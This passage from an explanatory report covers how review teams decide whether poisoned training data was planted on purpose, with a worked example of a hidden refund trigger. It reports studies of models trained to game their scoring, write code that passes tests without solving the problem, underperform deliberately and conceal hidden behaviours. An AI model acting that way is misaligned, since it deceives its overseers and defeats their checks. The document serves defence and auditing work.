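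It also helps if nobody reviews data they bought, labelled or loaded, if releasing a group from quarantine requires two people from different departments, and if someone outside the team rechecks a random sample of the cleared groups, since those go into training. If the sample is 10%, a reviewer who wrongly clears one group has a 10% chance of it being rechecked, and one who wrongly clears ten has a 65% chance of at least one being rechecked.

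None of this stops two insiders who work together. A signature also shows which key somebody used, not who used it. Someone who steals a contractor's password leaves a trail to the contractor. The panel should therefore specify whether it has concluded that someone planted the examples, that they came through a particular account, or that a particular person planted them. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before.

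### Clues for and against malice

Each of these clues makes malice more likely, but each also has an ordinary explanation.

| Clue | Ordinary explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Labels contradict the content, always in the same direction | A software fault or a misread instruction |
| The examples come from new accounts that share payment details or working hours | A supplier hired several people that week |
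| A rare pattern goes with one output that is valuable to somebody | A real product, promotion or rule |
| Someone edited the data just before a scheduled snapshot, or after review | A routine correction |
| Logs are missing for exactly the period in question | The system deletes old logs automatically |

The most informative clue is often whether someone would benefit from the output, because that suggests a motive. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes people who sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter so that their later malicious emails would get through. In another case, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which led the service VirusTotal to misclassify that family. It is easy to see who would benefit in both cases, but much harder if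 a model adds "Please consult a doctor" to its medical answers.

Other findings favour accident:

- The same pattern appears in trusted data from before the supplier's first delivery.
- A known process, such as a template or a translation program, reproduces the pattern when the team runs it.
- The errors point in many directions, and none of them would be useful to anyone.
- The source announced the pattern openly, as the makers of a benchmark do with a canary string.

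### Combining the clues

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a clue favours malice. It is the probability of seeing the clue if someone planted the group maliciously ($M$), divided by the probability of seeing it if nobody did ($\bar M$). Multiplying the odds before the clue by this ratio gives the odds after it:

$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(\bar M\mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\bar M)} \times \frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid \bar M)}$$

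Suppose, for illustration, that one flagged group in 200 is malicious, so the odds start at 1 to 199, and that the team finds three clues with likelihood ratios of 5, 20 and 10.

| Evidence so far | Odds of malice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The group is flagged | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| Answers contradict company policy (×5) | 5 to 199 | 2.5% |
| New, linked accounts (×20) | 100 to 199 | 33% |
| Rare phrase with a valuable output (×10) | 1,000 to 199 | 83% |

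Three fairly strong clues raise the probability of malice from 0.5% to 83%, which still leaves about one chance in six that nobody acted maliciously. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If only one flagged group in 2,000 were malicious, rather than one in 200, the same clues would raise the probability to only 33%, and the public record of attacks is too thin for a team to know which starting probability is right.

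A clue's ratio is the probability that it appears in an attack divided by the probability that it appears in a harmless group. A team has many harmless groups from which to estimate the denominator, but few or no confirmed attacks from which to estimate the numerator. Because the numerator can't exceed 1, a clue that appears in 5% of harmless groups has a ratio of at most 20. The ratios of 5 and 10 are the upper limits for clues that appear in 20% and 10% of harmless groups.

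Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent. If they are, all three should occur together in only 1 harmless group in 1,000, since $0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. But clues often share a cause. A contractor that has just hired ten people and given them a bad instruction sheet will produce new linked accounts, answers that contradict policy and an odd repeated phrase, all without malice. If 1 harmless group in 100 has all three clues for reasons like this, their combined ratio is at most 100, not 1,000, and the probability of malice is at most 33%. When setting the ratio for a second clue, the team should estimate how often that clue occurs in harmless groups that already have the first.

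The calculation should leave out the embedding anomaly and the retraining experiment. The starting odds already account for the anomaly because they are for flagged groups, so counting it again would inflate the result. The retraining experiment measures an effect, so it provides little evidence about intent.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme about backdoored models, calls defence redundancy a critical insight of the programme. For a team judging whether an anomaly is malicious, redundancy means having evidence that could fail for different reasons. An outlier score and an account log provide this better than five outlier scores from the same embeddings, which amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

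### How much certainty each action needs

Let $p$ be the probability that the suspicion is correct, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of doing nothing when it is, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of acting when it isn't. Acting is cheaper on average when $p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, so the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

With invented costs, the thresholds differ enormously.

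| Action | Suspicion | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine for two weeks | The group is harmful | $500 | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| Exclude from training for good | The group is harmful | $5,000 | $500,000 | 1% |
| Suspend a supplier's access | The supplier acted maliciously | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| Accuse a person or company | The accused acted maliciously | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | 95% |

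Quarantine is worthwhile even when the probability that a group is harmful is well below 1%. Quarantining all 200 groups would cost about $100,000 in delays, but would prevent a loss of $500,000 if one of them were harmful. An accusation on the same evidence would be wrong 199 times out of 200. At a probability of 83%, the team could suspend the supplier but not accuse it, because even at 95%, one accusation in 20 would be false.

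A false accusation harms mainly the accused. A review team that considers only the harm to itself will require too little evidence before accusing someone, which is a good reason to include panel members from outside the team.

### The refund group, from alarm to verdict

Suppose the team in the refund example had followed this procedure from the first alarm. An engineer who had no part in the purchase copies the whole delivery of 20,000 questions and answers, records the hashes and blocks the 200 flagged examples. Two reviewers who don't know the supplier write nearly the same sentence: when the question contains "under ledger nine", the answer promises a refund that company policy doesn't allow.

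Of the 200 answers with the phrase, 168 (84%) promise a refund, compared with 396 (2%) of the other 19,800. The search finds no examples with the phrase in 60,000 older conversations, but it finds 30 more in a delivery that nobody has loaded yet. The engineer quarantines those 30 too.

A reviewer asks the billing department whether "ledger nine" ever meant anything, without saying why. Nobody remembers a promotion by that name, but the company took over a smaller firm some years ago and never received its marketing records.

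Security staff trace all 230 examples to three accounts at one annotation contractor. The contractor opened the accounts within two days of each other, and all three used the same internet address. The retraining experiment then confirms that the flagged group causes the refund promises.

The team excludes all 230 examples from training because they teach the model to break company policy, regardless of who wrote them or why.

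The panel has the three clues from the calculation and an 83% probability of malice. It suspends the contractor's access and asks for the annotators' instructions and the records of who was working that week. It words the request as it would in any quality check and doesn't mention an attack.

The contractor replies that it opened 40 accounts in those two days for new staff, and that everyone in its office shares one internet address. The panel would now expect new accounts with a shared address from this contractor whether or not anyone meant harm. If the panel lowers the likelihood ratio for this evidence from 20 to 2, the odds of malice fall to 100 to 199, a probability of 33%. Even 33% may be too high. The three annotators worked from an instruction sheet about refunds, which the contractor no longer has, and that sheet could explain both the phrase and the forbidden refunds.

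The panel classifies the anomaly as "harmful, intent undetermined". It restores the contractor's access, arranges a closer check of its next deliveries, and adds the phrase to the tests for every future model. The panel also records that it would reopen the case if it obtained the instruction sheet or the smaller firm's marketing records, or if a customer used the phrase to ask for a refund.

If the team had found a leaflet from the smaller firm offering refunds "under ledger nine", it would have concluded that the anomaly was an accident and told the contractor that its instructions were out of date. If the logs had shown one person using all three accounts, and that person had later used the phrase to claim refunds as a customer, the panel might well have put the probability of malice above 95%. Without such evidence, the panel should leave the verdict undetermined rather than pick one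 just to close the case. This does little harm here, because the data stays out of training either way.

### How well people do this

No published test covers both finding a planted group and judging the intent behind it, but some studies cover parts of this task.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which four teams searched a language model and its training data for a hidden objective, without being told what it was. The researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and three of the teams discovered this. People can therefore find something planted without knowing beforehand what it is, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. In a different exercise, investigators who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately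 underperforming.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator so that researchers can repeat the test many times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

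With ordinary chat alone, the investigator, Haiku 4.5, succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model generate many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue. Averaged across tools, success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest. A stronger investigator might do better, since Haiku 4.5 often failed to use the tools it had.

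In one of the failures, a tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems. The hidden behaviour was writing programs that passed the given tests without solving the problem, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. In another, summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding evidence is easier than identifying the behaviour behind it. Reviewers could make the same kind of mistake in step 3, so two of them should describe the pattern separately.

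Evidence can also narrow a search too early. When the investigator had summaries of earlier tests to read, it questioned the model about a third as often, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. A reviewer who starts from a flagged cluster may likewise stop looking once they can explain the cluster.

All 56 AuditBench models had something planted in them, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would wrongly find malicious tampering in a clean model. A team needs that rate more than any other number to set its threshold for calling an anomaly malicious.

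People do much worse when they have to recognise poison one example at a time. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which people identified only 4.45% of poisoned code examples. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of models for program code, adds that reviewers in that study took much longer to detect triggers adapted to each piece of code than simpler ones. It also cites work by Sun and colleagues in which developers had an F1 score of 0.43. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect reviewer would score 1. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if half of the examples were poisoned.

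The plan to read ten random examples from each flagged group assumes that reviewers recognise poison on sight. If half of a group is poisoned, a reviewer who recognises every poisoned example would miss the poison only about once in a thousand times, but one with a 4.45% chance of recognising each poisoned example, independently of the others, would miss it about 80% of the time.

The estimate is probably too pessimistic for a fixed trigger, because a phrase that looks innocent in one example looks odd when it recurs in several. It is more realistic for a trigger that differs in every example. Finding nothing suspicious when reading a group's examples is therefore only weak evidence that the group is harmless, and the corpus search and the retraining experiment matter most when the examples look ordinary.

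### What official guidance says about intent

Official guidance supports much of this procedure but gives little help in judging intent. The data security sheet announced in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) is written for defence contractors, federal agencies, and operators of national security systems and critical infrastructure. It covers provenance, hashes, signatures, supplier certification and the removal of anomalies before training. Its only test for an attacker is how quickly a system's performance changes. Gradual changes are more likely to be drift, a natural change in the input data over time, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to come from someone trying to compromise the model.

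This test can flag innocent changes and miss backdoors. One of the sheet's examples of drift, a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, is abrupt but innocent. A backdoor may hardly change accuracy on ordinary inputs, as in the stop-sign example. An abrupt change is a reason to investigate, but its likelihood ratio is probably small.

NIST repeats Khaddaj and colleagues' argument about backdoors and natural features. It also describes poison forensics as a way to trace an attack to its source, which here means a set of examples. NIST's chapter on poisoning has no test for whether whoever created those examples meant harm.

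*LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, covers both deliberate problems, such as malicious actors inserting harmful data, and accidental ones, such as users unknowingly entering confidential information that may later appear in a model's answers. Its controls, such as tracking where data came from, keeping old versions and vetting suppliers, apply to both. They produce the records needed for steps 1 and 6, but OWASP doesn't explain how to judge intent from them.

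The EU AI Act distinguishes between faults and attacks. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies in paragraph 4. Paragraph 5 covers attacks and calls, where appropriate, for measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a company finds stop signs labelled "speed limit", either paragraph could apply, and neither explains how to tell an attack from a fault. Paragraph 5 also begins by referring to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't clearly include an employee with permission to edit the data, although its later list of attacks doesn't specify who the attacker is.
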